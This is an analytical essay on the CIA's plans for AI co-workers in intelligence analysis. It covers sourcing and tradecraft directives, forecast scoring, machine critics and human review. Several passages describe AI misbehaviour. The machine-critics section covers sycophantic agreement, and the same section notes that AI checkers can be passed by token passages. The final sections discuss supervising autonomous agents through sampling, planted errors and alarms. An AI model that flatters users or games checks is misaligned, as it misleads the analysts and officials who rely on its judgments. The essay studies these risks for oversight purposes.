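Actual rates can be much higher than 2%. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. The assistants were consumer products that searched the open web, and their models are now more than a year old. A newer model working from selected reports should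 do considerably better. The CIA would need to measure the improvement on its own material, counting errors per sentence as well as per paper.

### Sourcing rules, and whether an analyst can cite a machine

US intelligence agencies' detailed rules on citing sources predate the general use of language models. The main one is Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in January 2015. It requires an endnote whenever the text names a source or when a judgment, an alternative view or a confidence level depends on one. The endnote should point to the most original source in usable form. So if an AI co-worker finds the clerk's information in a colleague's old assessment, the analyst should trace it back to the raw report and cite that.

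A reader who looks up the source should be able to see why it is relevant, and if that isn't obvious, the paper has to include an explanation. The endnote about the supply ships in the earlier example would break this rule, because the clerk's report has no information about where the ships came from.

The directive also requires a descriptor, a short note on anything about a source's quality that bears on the judgment. For secret sources, the descriptor must come from the source document, and an analyst who changes it substantially must say so and explain why. A drafting tool could easily break this rule, for example by changing "a source with indirect access" to "a well-placed source" to avoid repeating a phrase.

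Longer papers should also have a source summary statement, which describes the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence and identifies the sources most important to the key judgments. A tool could easily draft one. But if the tool also proposed the judgments, its list of the most important sources would be another account of its own reasoning, with the weakness that The Cipher Brief describes.

Whether an analyst can cite the AI's own output depends on what the AI contributed. If it only improved the wording, there is nothing to cite. If it summarised raw reports, the analyst should cite the reports. If a claim came from the model's general knowledge, the analyst needs to find a proper source for it or delete it.

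An AI output is harder to source when no single document contains it. Suppose an AI agent reads two years of port reporting and calculates that the navy clears the basin for an average of nine days, and the analyst relies on this to call a three-week clearance unusual. The directive's definition of a source covers the calculation, because it includes data that contributes to or affects the basis for analysis. But a reader who repeats the request may get eight or 11 days, so the analyst should save the output, the question, the model's version and the list of reports. The directive already has a rule for sources that might disappear, and gives a chat transcript as one example. The agency must keep a record for at least a year, and often longer for papers whose judgments cover a set period.

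Federal News Network reported that a newer standard, ICS 206-01 of December 2024, sets out how officers should cite AI-generated reporting and services, including generative AI. It covers public information, commercial information and open-source intelligence, so it doesn't clearly settle how to cite an assistant that works on secret reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list of the rules that have become public, still gives the 2015 version of Directive 206. That version lets agencies ask for guidance on new types of sources, and the CIA may have done so without announcing it.

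Sourcing requirements also depend on the product. According to Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT*, a guide to the newer standard, a daily media summary must identify its sources, and a full assessment must also describe their quality. An analyst who pastes an AI summary into an assessment may therefore include sentences that identify their sources but don't describe the quality of those sources.

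Directive 206 covers papers from an agency's analytic staff, so it wouldn't apply to the first AI-generated report if that was a raw report from the Directorate of Operations. But such a report would go into the databases that analysts search. An AI co-worker could retrieve it there and cite it as an ordinary source, even though another model wrote it and might have dropped a caveat. Analysts could check for this if every AI-written raw report carried a label and a link to the officer's original notes.

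### How much time drafting tools save

Experiments outside intelligence work have found that AI saves a lot of time on short pieces of writing. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave 453 professionals tasks such as writing press releases and short reports. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% better. The tasks took about half an hour and didn't require checking claims against conflicting sources.

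Evidence from offices is more mixed. In a British government trial published in 2025, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A 2025 evaluation of the Department for Business and Trade's own pilot, which had 1,000 licences, found that users wrote reports and summaries faster and better, but found no robust evidence that the department became more productive. People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those tools are out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to time analysts instead of asking them.

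Checking a draft against its sources could use up much of the time an AI tool saves. Suppose a paper takes six hours to write and the tool saves 40% of that, or 144 minutes. Spending an extra three minutes comparing each of 40 sentences with its source would take 120 minutes, leaving a net saving of 24. An analyst who wrote the paper unaided would have less to check, having read the reports while writing. Using the tool for editing or outlining keeps more of the saving because the analyst already knows what the sources say.

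The CIA would also have to decide how to use any time it saved. Frost told the April summit that AI helps analysts provide credible assessments faster, according to SCSP, while McCool argued that the real measures of success were scalability and completeness. An analyst who saves two hours on the port paper could use them to look harder at the dredging explanation or to write a second paper, and a manager who counts papers will encourage the second paper.

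### Replacing the finished paper

Some writers think that writing assessments faster misses the larger opportunity. William Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, has argued for several years that intelligence analysis risks becoming obsolete. In *Agile Analysis* (2023), he pointed out that commercial satellite companies had led the public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine, so governments no longer had such information to themselves. He proposed a seven-step process in which analysts and collection experts work with data engineers and software developers to produce finished intelligence.

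*Software-Defined Intelligence*, his later article in the CIA's journal, extends the argument from analysis to intelligence work as a whole. He sets out six forms of what he calls software-defined intelligence and proposes investments and policy changes to bring them about. He argues that accelerating technological change, evident in generative AI, puts more pressure on the agencies to overhaul their processes to meet customers' demands.

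The Cipher Brief article calls this kind of reform too modest and proposes that the finished paper no longer be the main product. Analysts would record each judgment as structured data, including how reliable a source is, how much weight it deserves and how it relates to other events. AI would sort incoming material and connect it to these records, and customers could query the whole collection at any time. In the port case, the State Department official could ask why the analyst rejected the dredging explanation. If satellites photographed troops near the basin on 2 March, the assessment would change that day, whereas a paper from February would not.

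Dated judgments would also make accuracy measurable. The article suggests the Brier score, which for a single forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the analyst gave a larger exercise a 70% chance, the score would be 0.09 if it took place and 0.49 if it didn't. One score means little, but the average over several hundred forecasts would show how accurate an analyst or a tool is. Nobody may edit a forecast after it is made. The authors are developing such a system and admit that they haven't yet shown its value over a long track record.

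A system that answers officials' questions live would have to replace some advantages of the written paper. Everyone at a meeting can read the same paper and know that named reviewers approved it. If two officials ask a database different questions, they may arrive with different answers that no analyst has seen. McCool said at the summit that analysts should be free to experiment widely without exposing unrefined output to policymakers, which is difficult if policymakers question the system directly. Tailoring answers to each official is also risky, because the system may learn to give answers the official likes to hear.

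The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* argues enthusiastically for letting policymakers query intelligence directly, but it also predicts that trusted judgment and validation will become more valuable as information moves faster. A sensible compromise would be to keep the reviewed paper for major judgments and let readers search the evidence and rejected explanations behind each one. Each judgment would still have an author, and the official could look into the dredging question without waiting for a new paper.

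The software could still change how analysts think, even if the CIA keeps the paper. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, warns that platforms which reward speed and legibility can gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Edmondson doesn't accuse anyone of intending this. The pressure comes from how the systems work, and it rarely causes an immediate error. An analyst who thought the evidence about the port was too thin for a judgment could once leave the page blank for another day. An AI co-worker can fill it with a clear paragraph in seconds, and the analyst then has to explain to a manager why the paper isn't ready.

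Edmondson's article presents an argument without measurements, and a decline that seldom produces visible mistakes is hard to prove or disprove. The dated forecasts that The Cipher Brief article recommends would help. If analysts' forecasts scored worse after the AI co-workers arrived, or if analysts almost never concluded that the evidence was insufficient, the agency would have reason to think Edmondson was right.

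## Testing conclusions and checking drafts against analytic standards

Ellis also wanted the AI co-workers to compare drafts with the analytic standards and help test the drafts' conclusions. These are different tasks, because a draft can meet every standard and still reach the wrong conclusion. The analyst in the port case could follow all the standards, judge a landing very unlikely, and still see one happen in March.

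### The rules in Directive 203

In 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress told the intelligence agencies to adopt common standards. Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. Its current text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Papers must also meet nine "tradecraft standards".

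Ordinary software can check parts of these nine standards with fixed rules, for instance by comparing a draft's words with an approved list. Checking the rest requires interpreting the evidence.

| Tradecraft standard | What software can check by rule | What needs judgment in the port paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Source quality | Each cited report has a description of its source | Whether the description shows how little the clerk knows about the island |
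| 2. Uncertainty | Likelihood words are on the approved list | Whether "likely" fits the evidence |
| 3. Information, assumptions and judgments kept apart | Factual sentences have citations | Whether the paper admits assuming that satellites would have seen troops |
| 4. Alternatives | A passage on alternatives exists | Whether dredging gets a fair hearing |
| 5. Relevance | Almost nothing | Whether the paper helps the official decide about a warning |
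| 6. Clear, logical argument | The main message comes first | Whether the evidence supports "larger than last year's" |
| 7. Change or consistency | The paper cites the last assessment on the subject | Whether it explains why the judgment changed |
| 8. Accuracy | Nothing until March | Whether the forecast was as good as the evidence allowed |
| 9. Visual information | Maps and charts have labels | Whether a map of the basin would help |

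A language model can attempt the right-hand column, but its answers are matters of judgment, and engineers need examples of good analysis to test them against. The obvious choice is finished papers that reviewers at ODNI and the agencies have scored. However, van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, questioned whether ODNI's scoring method is reliable (two reviewers would give a paper similar scores) and valid (a high score means good analysis). A model tuned to match the reviewers' scores would also reproduce their mistakes. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, has publicly requested ways to measure the quality of reasoning in reports, specifically whether a report addresses all the key evidence, evaluates it properly and draws accurate inferences.

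ODNI has amended the directive since 2015, but only to strengthen the role of its analytic ombuds, an official who hears complaints about bias, and to require annual training. Neither amendment mentions AI. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) calls for an update that makes clear who owns analysis produced with AI. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that a newer directive on AI partly closes the gap, and argues that the standards should cover the data, prompts and choice of model behind a judgment. Congress may also act. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported in May, has a section on improving the agencies' AI policies and standards.

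### Checking one key judgment

The port paper's key judgment is, "The navy is likely preparing a larger exercise than last year's, and we have moderate confidence that it does not intend to land on the island in March." This breaks the directive, even though it sounds like something an intelligence agency would write.

The directive separates likelihood, which is about an event, from confidence, which is about the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. Analysts have to express likelihood with these terms:

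| Term | Equivalent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive discourages mixing terms from the two columns and requires a disclaimer in any paper that does. It also forbids putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, an error that simple software would always catch. The port judgment makes this error by combining "likely" with "moderate confidence".

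Fixing it is harder. If the tool just splits the sentence in two, the official still won't know how likely a landing is. A better version would be, "The navy is likely preparing a larger exercise than last year's. It is very unlikely to land on the island in March. We have moderate confidence in these judgments." But the analyst never said a landing was "very unlikely," which means a 5 to 20% chance. A tool that offered this version as a correction of style would be adding a forecast, so it should ask the analyst for the likelihood instead.

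The judgment has another problem that no word list would catch. The paper gives evidence about this year's berths and supply ships but none about last year's exercise. A good reviewer, human or machine, would ask how many berths the navy reserved for that exercise.

A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that the probability scale is prone to miscalculation, misunderstanding and apathy among analysts, and proposed a simpler one. Software could reduce the apathy by showing the percentages whenever an analyst types "likely". It could also prompt the analyst for a numerical probability, which the agency could later compare with what happened.

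### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. By the directive's definitions, 55 to 80% of the events that analysts call "likely" should happen. If nearly all of them do, the analysts are too cautious.

The Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a larger exercise really has a 70% chance. An analyst who forecasts 70% will on average score

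0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

An analyst who forecasts 90% to sound decisive will score

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

The exaggeration worsens the score by 0.04. In general, if the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second part is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance. The overconfident analyst's average score here is 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%.

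Calibration alone isn't enough. If the navy holds a large exercise in half of all years, an analyst who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. Suppose another analyst says 80% in half the years and 20% in the rest, and the exercises happen at those rates. Her average Brier score will be 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the first analyst, and lower is better. Under the directive, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong.

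The CIA could score papers that give probabilities only in words. Reading "likely" as 67.5%, the middle of its range, would add at most about 0.016 to the average score. Vague outcomes are the bigger obstacle. "Larger exercise" could mean more ships, more troops or more days, and an AI co-worker could prompt the analyst to specify which before the paper goes out. "Moderate confidence" can't be scored this way because it isn't a prediction.

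### How a model can test a conclusion

The simplest test is to ask the model for the best case against the draft. In the port example, that case might be that an exercise is good cover for an invasion, as when Russia held exercises in Belarus just before it attacked Ukraine in February 2022. This doesn't make a landing likely, but the analyst should now explain in the paper why they reject the comparison.

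The model can also list the draft's assumptions. The directive requires papers to state any assumption an argument depends on and to explain what follows if the assumption is false. The port paper assumes that a satellite would have photographed any troops that were gathering.

According to McMahon, a senior government analyst, a tool can meet the standards on assumptions and alternatives only if it separates facts from interpretations of them. In his example, a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street. Summarising this as "drove evasively" is already a conclusion. The tool should give the facts, add that they may indicate an attempt to escape surveillance, and cite a source for that suggestion. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should withdraw the suggestion.

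To find contrary evidence that the analyst left out, the model needs to search beyond the draft and the reports it cites. It should search for what each rival explanation predicts, such as dredging contracts or cancelled leave, using only material the analyst has permission to see.

Finally, the model can compare the explanations. CIA analysts have long done this by hand, using analysis of competing hypotheses, and The Cipher Brief's article argues that AI makes it possible at scale. One version uses probabilities, as in the table below. The top row has invented starting probabilities, and each row of evidence shows how probable that evidence would be if each explanation were true.

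| | Exercise | Dredging | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Two supply ships in the basin | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Contractor complains about dredging schedule | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| No troops in the images | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Result (rounded)** | **67%** | **27%** | **7%** |

The result for each column is the product of its numbers divided by the sum of all three products. The table leaves out the reserved berths because all three explanations predict them equally well, so the berths don't help an analyst choose between the explanations. An analyst can easily overlook this because the berths prompted the inquiry.

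Suppose the satellites never photographed the barracks, so the "no troops" row must be removed. The probability of an exercise falls to 54%, and that of a landing rises from 7% to 24%. In the directive's terms, the exercise drops from "likely" to "roughly even chance" and a landing rises from "very unlikely" to "unlikely". The key judgment therefore depends on one set of images, which the analyst should check first.

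The percentages are only as accurate as the guesses they are based on. The method also treats each piece of evidence as independent and assumes that only one explanation is true, though a navy can dredge a basin and hold an exercise in the same month. But even when the exact numbers are doubtful, the method is useful because it shows which evidence matters most.

### How machine critics fail

Language models tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it. Developers have worked on this since, but an analyst who asks, "This holds up, doesn't it?" still encourages the model to agree. The platform could give the model the reports without the draft, ask for its conclusion, and then compare that conclusion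 with the draft's. It could also ask separate sessions to argue for the exercise and for the landing. If both arguments sound equally convincing, the analyst can't tell which is right from how well they are written.

A critic may also share the drafter's errors. If a model changed "a supervisor thinks" to "the navy intends" because it treated the difference as minor, the same model may well miss the error in review. Suppose a draft has 40 sourced sentences and a 2% error rate, for an average of 0.8 errors. A critic that catches 90% of them leaves 0.08, but one that catches only half, because it makes the same kind of error, leaves 0.4.

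Using another company's model to check a draft helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The CIA should therefore test a checker on actual mistakes from its drafting tools, as well as on errors planted by people.

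The third danger is that the checker will pass drafts that meet the standards only in form. If it requires a passage on alternative explanations, a drafting tool can produce one in seconds by raising a weak alternative and dismissing it. The Cipher Brief's article warns that tradecraft can become a performance even without AI. With AI, one program could write a token passage like this and another could approve it.

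Automatic scores can miss the difference between sound analysis and text that only sounds like an intelligence report. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) tested language models on intelligence analysis exercises. The models wrote good reports from the evidence they received but lacked deep analytical reasoning, and in one case speculatively connected two people because their names were similar. Standard measures of text similarity gave high scores even across different datasets, because the reports shared so much vocabulary. The models are now old, but using a better model doesn't fix this flaw in the measures.

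Too much criticism is also a problem. Pfaff warns that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. If the tool attaches 15 objections to every draft and 13 are useless, analysts will soon click past all of them. The agency should count how many objections led to changes that a reviewer considered improvements.

### IARPA's REASON programme

The agencies' best-documented attempt to build such a critic is REASON, which stands for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online. It is meant to work like a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning, not to write the report. According to IARPA's *REASON*, the software would suggest evidence the analyst hadn't considered, including contrary evidence, and help determine which explanation has the strongest support.

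IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) explains the need for REASON with the case of "Curveball", a fabricator who supplied virtually all the American intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities. It recounts that analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and that policymakers never heard about the evidence that he was lying. A tool like REASON might have brought the contrary reports to the analysts' attention, but it couldn't have made anyone act on them.

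According to HSToday, the programme defines evidence as information that supports or opposes a judgment, and reasoning as the stated justification for that judgment. The software can assess only what the analyst wrote down, so an analyst who believes a clerk because of ten years' experience with port officials has to write that down for the software to consider it.

DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips* said REASON would run in two phases, of 24 and 18 months, and produce comments at the push of a button. Proposals were due in May 2023, so a programme that began that autumn would end in the spring of 2027. IARPA planned for an independent team to test whether the tools improve reports. The results would be the most relevant public evidence about this part of Ellis's plan, but IARPA has not published any. It is also unknown whether the CIA will use anything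 from REASON in its AI co-workers.

### AI forecasts against skilled people

Forecasting contests offer better evidence about judgment, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which puts the same questions about future events to language models and to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By the formula above, being an extra 14 percentage points away from the true chance on every question would produce that gap of 0.02.

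Extending its trend line, the institute projected that the models would catch up around November 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and current models are far stronger, so they may well have caught up by now.

Models can also help people forecast. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a student policy memo by Bokhari, cites a 2024 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues. People who could consult a language model made forecasts that were roughly a quarter more accurate than the control group's. A second assistant, which the researchers had designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen, helped about as much. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having to discuss the question at all. If so, even mediocre objections from a machine critic might make an analyst think again.

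Bokhari would have AI draft most explanations of current events so that analysts have more time to forecast, with people reviewing the AI's work rather than AI reviewing theirs. The contest results suggest a different division of work. If models forecast about as well as the best people, analysts should at least see the model's forecast, preferably after committing to their own.

Contest questions are easier to judge than most intelligence questions because they have clear wording and a deadline, the information is mostly public, and nobody is trying to deceive the forecaster in particular. A good score is encouraging evidence about the port case, but it doesn't settle how a model would do with one clerk and a navy that wants to hide its plans. As with crisis warning, the CIA would have to run its own test, using old secret reports and questions whose answers it now knows.

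### The 2024 objection, two years on

The sceptical 2024 article in the CIA's journal expressed doubt that generative AI could cope with scarce and contradictory evidence. According to the article, experienced analysts fill gaps in the evidence with tacit knowledge, which they can't fully put into words.

The part about contradictory evidence is outdated. Weighing conflicting reports is a reasoning task, and models in late 2026 are very good at reasoning. They can consider hundreds of reports together, follow several explanations at once, and detect when two statements can't both be true. In the 2024 experiments with intelligence exercises, it was hard to get a model to take everything into account in a single prompt, but current agents can search and reread for hours.

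Better reasoning doesn't make up for missing sources, but human analysts face the same shortage, and the forecasting results give little reason to assume that they cope with it better than a model does. The strongest remaining argument for human analysts is their local knowledge. An analyst who has met the port officials may know how they talk, which no report records, and notice when a phrase is out of character.

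Developers can train models on mathematics and programming because software can check the answers immediately. Whether an intelligence judgment was right often remains unclear, or becomes clear only years later, so models have less feedback to learn from. Analysts have the same problem, which is a good reason to record forecasts.

Even if the objection holds for using AI to reach conclusions, it is much weaker against using AI to criticize them. When evidence is thin, the most useful thing a tool can do is point out how thin it is, and the same article predicted that AI assistants would warn analysts about bias in their writing. According to The Cipher Brief, rigorous analysis is harder to speed up than data-rich kinds of collection. This is probably true, and it suggests judging a tool that critiques drafts by the faults it finds rather than the hours it saves.

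### Who writes the checking rules

A checker needs detailed instructions. Under the directive, papers "should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses", but somebody has to decide what counts as plausible. ODNI writes the directive and the criteria for rating papers. The CIA may add its own standards, and its engineers or contractors would write the prompts that apply all of these in software. The supplier's training also affects which claims a model flags as doubtful. No rule requires the CIA to publish its prompts, and changing one line of a prompt could change how every later draft is reviewed.

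The question is pressing because officials already disagree about what the standards mean. President Trump and Ratcliffe have promised to root out what they consider a left-wing tilt in intelligence, according to Simple News Channel's repost of the Politico story. On 20 February 2026, seven weeks before Ellis's speech, Ratcliffe ordered 19 CIA papers from the previous decade to be retracted or substantially revised. The CIA (2026) said the papers fell short of its tradecraft standards and weren't independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds, and an internal review led by Ellis agreed. Ellis had therefore applied the standards himself in a disputed case shortly before he promised software to compare drafts with them.

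The agency released redacted versions of three papers, about women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. The agency did not identify in its announcement which standard each paper failed. Lawfare's *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* defends the paper on white extremist movements, noting that it focused on supporters of groups including two that the first Trump administration had itself named in its counterterrorism strategy.

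Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked at the White House under both Biden and Trump, argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that the Director of National Intelligence can rewrite Directive 203 or use it as a pretext, and that Ratcliffe gave no evidence for his claims about the 19 papers. The administration says it is restoring objectivity. Curlee concedes that Ratcliffe found real problems in the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, including a rushed timetable.

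If engineers used the 19 retracted papers as examples of bad analysis, a model could learn to recognise their subject instead of their faults. Judging by the three released, it could then flag any paper about gender or sexuality, however well argued. There is no evidence that the CIA plans to train a model this way, but official retractions would be easy to justify as training examples.

Analysts faced pressure under earlier administrations too. A study by the research organisation RAND, reported by The Intercept (2024), includes examples from the Obama years. In it, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst recalls superiors telling analysts to avoid "specifically identified terms that might trigger criticism of administration policy". A manager who passed on such an instruction risked objections, but an AI checker could enforce it on every draft and label the changes as edits for clarity.

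Software could also make political pressure easier to resist. In July 2026 the White House released a CIA note alleging that China's Communist Party had resolved in 2018 to defeat Trump. According to Curlee, the note had no date, serial number, authoring office or source descriptions, and none of the required likelihood language. Even the simplest checker would have flagged these omissions, but the warnings would have helped only if the note had gone through the platform and someone had to sign for overriding them.

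The CIA could test for bias by giving the checker pairs of drafts with equally strong evidence but opposite political implications. If the checker raises nine objections to a paper on right-wing extremists and only two to a matching paper on left-wing extremists, the rules or the model need fixing. Analysts should be able to read the rules, and the agency should record who made each change and when.

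An ombuds could review those changes, but the office may be too weak. ODNI's ombuds reports to the same deputy director who oversees the reviews of papers, and CIA analysts normally have to complain inside their own agency first. Curlee wants Congress to put the standards into law and give the ombuds the protections of an inspector general. Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reports that ODNI's head of analysis, Trent Maul, has gained powers while ODNI's relations with the CIA remain tense. ODNI and the CIA could end up disagreeing about what a checker should enforce.

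Analysts' trust is already low. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic that the CIA ombudsman's annual survey found a significant rise in the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis since Trump returned to office. The survey is voluntary, its results are not public and nobody has said how many people answered, so the size of the problem is unclear. But analysts with such worries may treat a checker's comments as orders from above, even when the engineers meant them as suggestions.

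### One checker and many analysts

A single checker on every platform would hold everyone to the same standard, which is fair, but it would also make the same mistakes everywhere. If three human reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of catching a flaw, together they miss it 12.5% of the time. A checker that catches it 80% of the time is better than any one of them, but if the reviewers rely on it and stop looking, the flaw gets through 20% of the time. If they keep looking just as hard, it gets through only 2.5% of the time.

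A checker that compares drafts with earlier assessments threatens dissent more than accuracy, because it will most often flag drafts that disagree with those assessments. These flags may be correct, since the directive requires papers to explain a change of judgment, but they make agreeing less work than disagreeing, and analysts under a deadline will notice. The directive also warns against letting previous judgments unduly constrain analysis. A checker should apply that rule too, for example by prompting an analyst who repeats last year's conclusion to cite new evidence for it.

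Before the Iraq war, the CIA argued that aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were more suitable for rockets, and they were right. The specialists' dissent was valuable because they had different expertise and reached their view separately. If both agencies had run their drafts through the same model, and its output had favoured the CIA's reading, policymakers might have seen two agencies agree and taken this as confirmation.

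Agencies could reduce this risk by using checkers from different suppliers, though the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found limit the benefit. Exempting dissents from the automatic review, except for checks on sources and likelihood words, would help more. The directive already requires papers to bring significant differences between agencies to readers' attention. In the port case, a colleague who thinks a landing is likely should be able to say so in the paper and give reasons, even if the checker has marked every sentence of the dissent as inconsistent with the agency's view.

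## Keeping the important decisions with people

Ellis promised that people would make the "key decisions", but the CIA hasn't said which decisions are key. In the port case, at least four could qualify: what the analyst reads, which explanation they pursue, what the paper concludes, and what the agency sends to the State Department official.

Earlier choices settle most of a paper's content before a named manager approves sending it, even though that approval looks like the most important decision. If the triage tool ranked the contractor's complaint about dredging so low that nobody saw it, nobody considered dredging as an explanation, and the manager sees a well-argued paper about an exercise. The CIA could therefore have a person approve every paper and still leave most of the decisions to software.

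People can't approve everything either. An analyst who had to confirm the rank of each of 10,000 reports would have no use for a triage tool. A workable rule would treat a decision as key if a mistake could do serious harm and nobody later in the process is likely to notice it. Under this rule, dropping an explanation is a key decision, but choosing a title isn't. Setting the score below which reports drop out of the queue is also key, and someone may do that just once for the whole office. So is asking a source a follow-up question. If an AI co-worker suggests asking the clerk about landing craft, and the local security service is watching the clerk, that service can learn from the question what worries the CIA.

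The agency used to be more specific. When William Burns was director, its chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, said in SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A* that the human analyst "has primacy" and that machines did not replicate the judgment needed to weigh a source. He called AI a co-pilot and said analysts must be able to explain the data they cite and how they reach their conclusions. That is still a good test of whether a person made a decision. An analyst who signed the port paper but can't defend it without reopening the chat would fail that test.

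### What reviewers catch when output grows

A human review is meaningful only if the reviewer could realistically have rejected the draft. To do that, the reviewer needs the raw reports, enough time to read them, enough knowledge of the subject to spot errors, and a manager who accepts the delay.

Time is the easiest of these to lose. Suppose an office writes 100 drafts a month, and 4% of them contain a serious error, such as a guess presented as a fact. Reviewers who catch 75% of the errors find three and miss one. If AI co-workers triple the output to 300 drafts with the same error rate, there are 12 errors. Reviewers then have a third of the time for each draft and might catch only half of the errors, leaving six. Policymakers would receive six times as many papers with a serious error, even though the share of published papers with one has only doubled, from 1% to 2%.

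Better models would help. If they cut the error rate to 2%, the 300 drafts would contain six errors, and reviewers who still caught half would miss three. For reviewers to miss only one again, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.7%.

The office could also hire more reviewers, but the government has been shrinking. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the administration planned to cut about 1,200 positions at the CIA over several years. If the agency uses AI to make up for lost staff, each reviewer will have more drafts to check, even if the total number of drafts doesn't rise.

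Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors as the drafts get better. In a 2005 experiment, *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, as airport screeners do. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a draft is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 60 good papers in a row probably reads the next one less suspiciously.

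### From approving drafts to supervising agents

According to Defense One, Ellis expects AI to become an "autonomous mission partner" within ten years, with officers managing whole teams of agents so that the agency can do more work, faster. If that happens, AI would be much more independent than a co-pilot, and it would be impossible to review every output.

Suppose one officer supervises ten agents, and each takes 50 actions a day, such as running a search, merging two records or writing a paragraph. Checking all 500 actions at one minute each would take more than eight hours. If 1% of the actions are seriously wrong and the officer checks only 25 at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the wrong ones is about 22% (1 − 0.99²⁵).

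So the officer has to supervise in some other way. The most common approach in commercial software is to let agents act freely when a person can undo the action and to require approval when nobody can. An agent could search and draft alone, but would need approval before it sent a paper or a question to the field. This would stop most of the worst mistakes, but some harmful actions look routine. If an agent mistakes the clerk's report for a duplicate of a similar one and merges the two, it removes a source from the evidence. Because a person could undo the merge, the agent wouldn't need approval for it, and nobody would have a reason to check.

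Officers could also plant errors to see whether the agents or their supervisors notice, compare two agents' work on the same task, and set alarms for unusual behaviour, such as an agent suddenly opening thousands of files. This kind of supervision is more like running a factory than editing a paper, and a person can do it well without knowing why a particular paper uses the word "likely".

### The "Emergent Intelligence" proposal

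The fullest public sketch of such a future appeared in the CIA's journal four months before Ellis spoke. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) proposes replacing the traditional sequence of collecting, processing, analysing and distributing intelligence with teams of people and AI that do all four at once. Grunspan had directed the "Digital Futures" group in the agency's digital directorate, where the other two still worked. The article gives their own views, not CIA policy, but the last phase of their proposal sounds a lot like Ellis's "autonomous mission partner".

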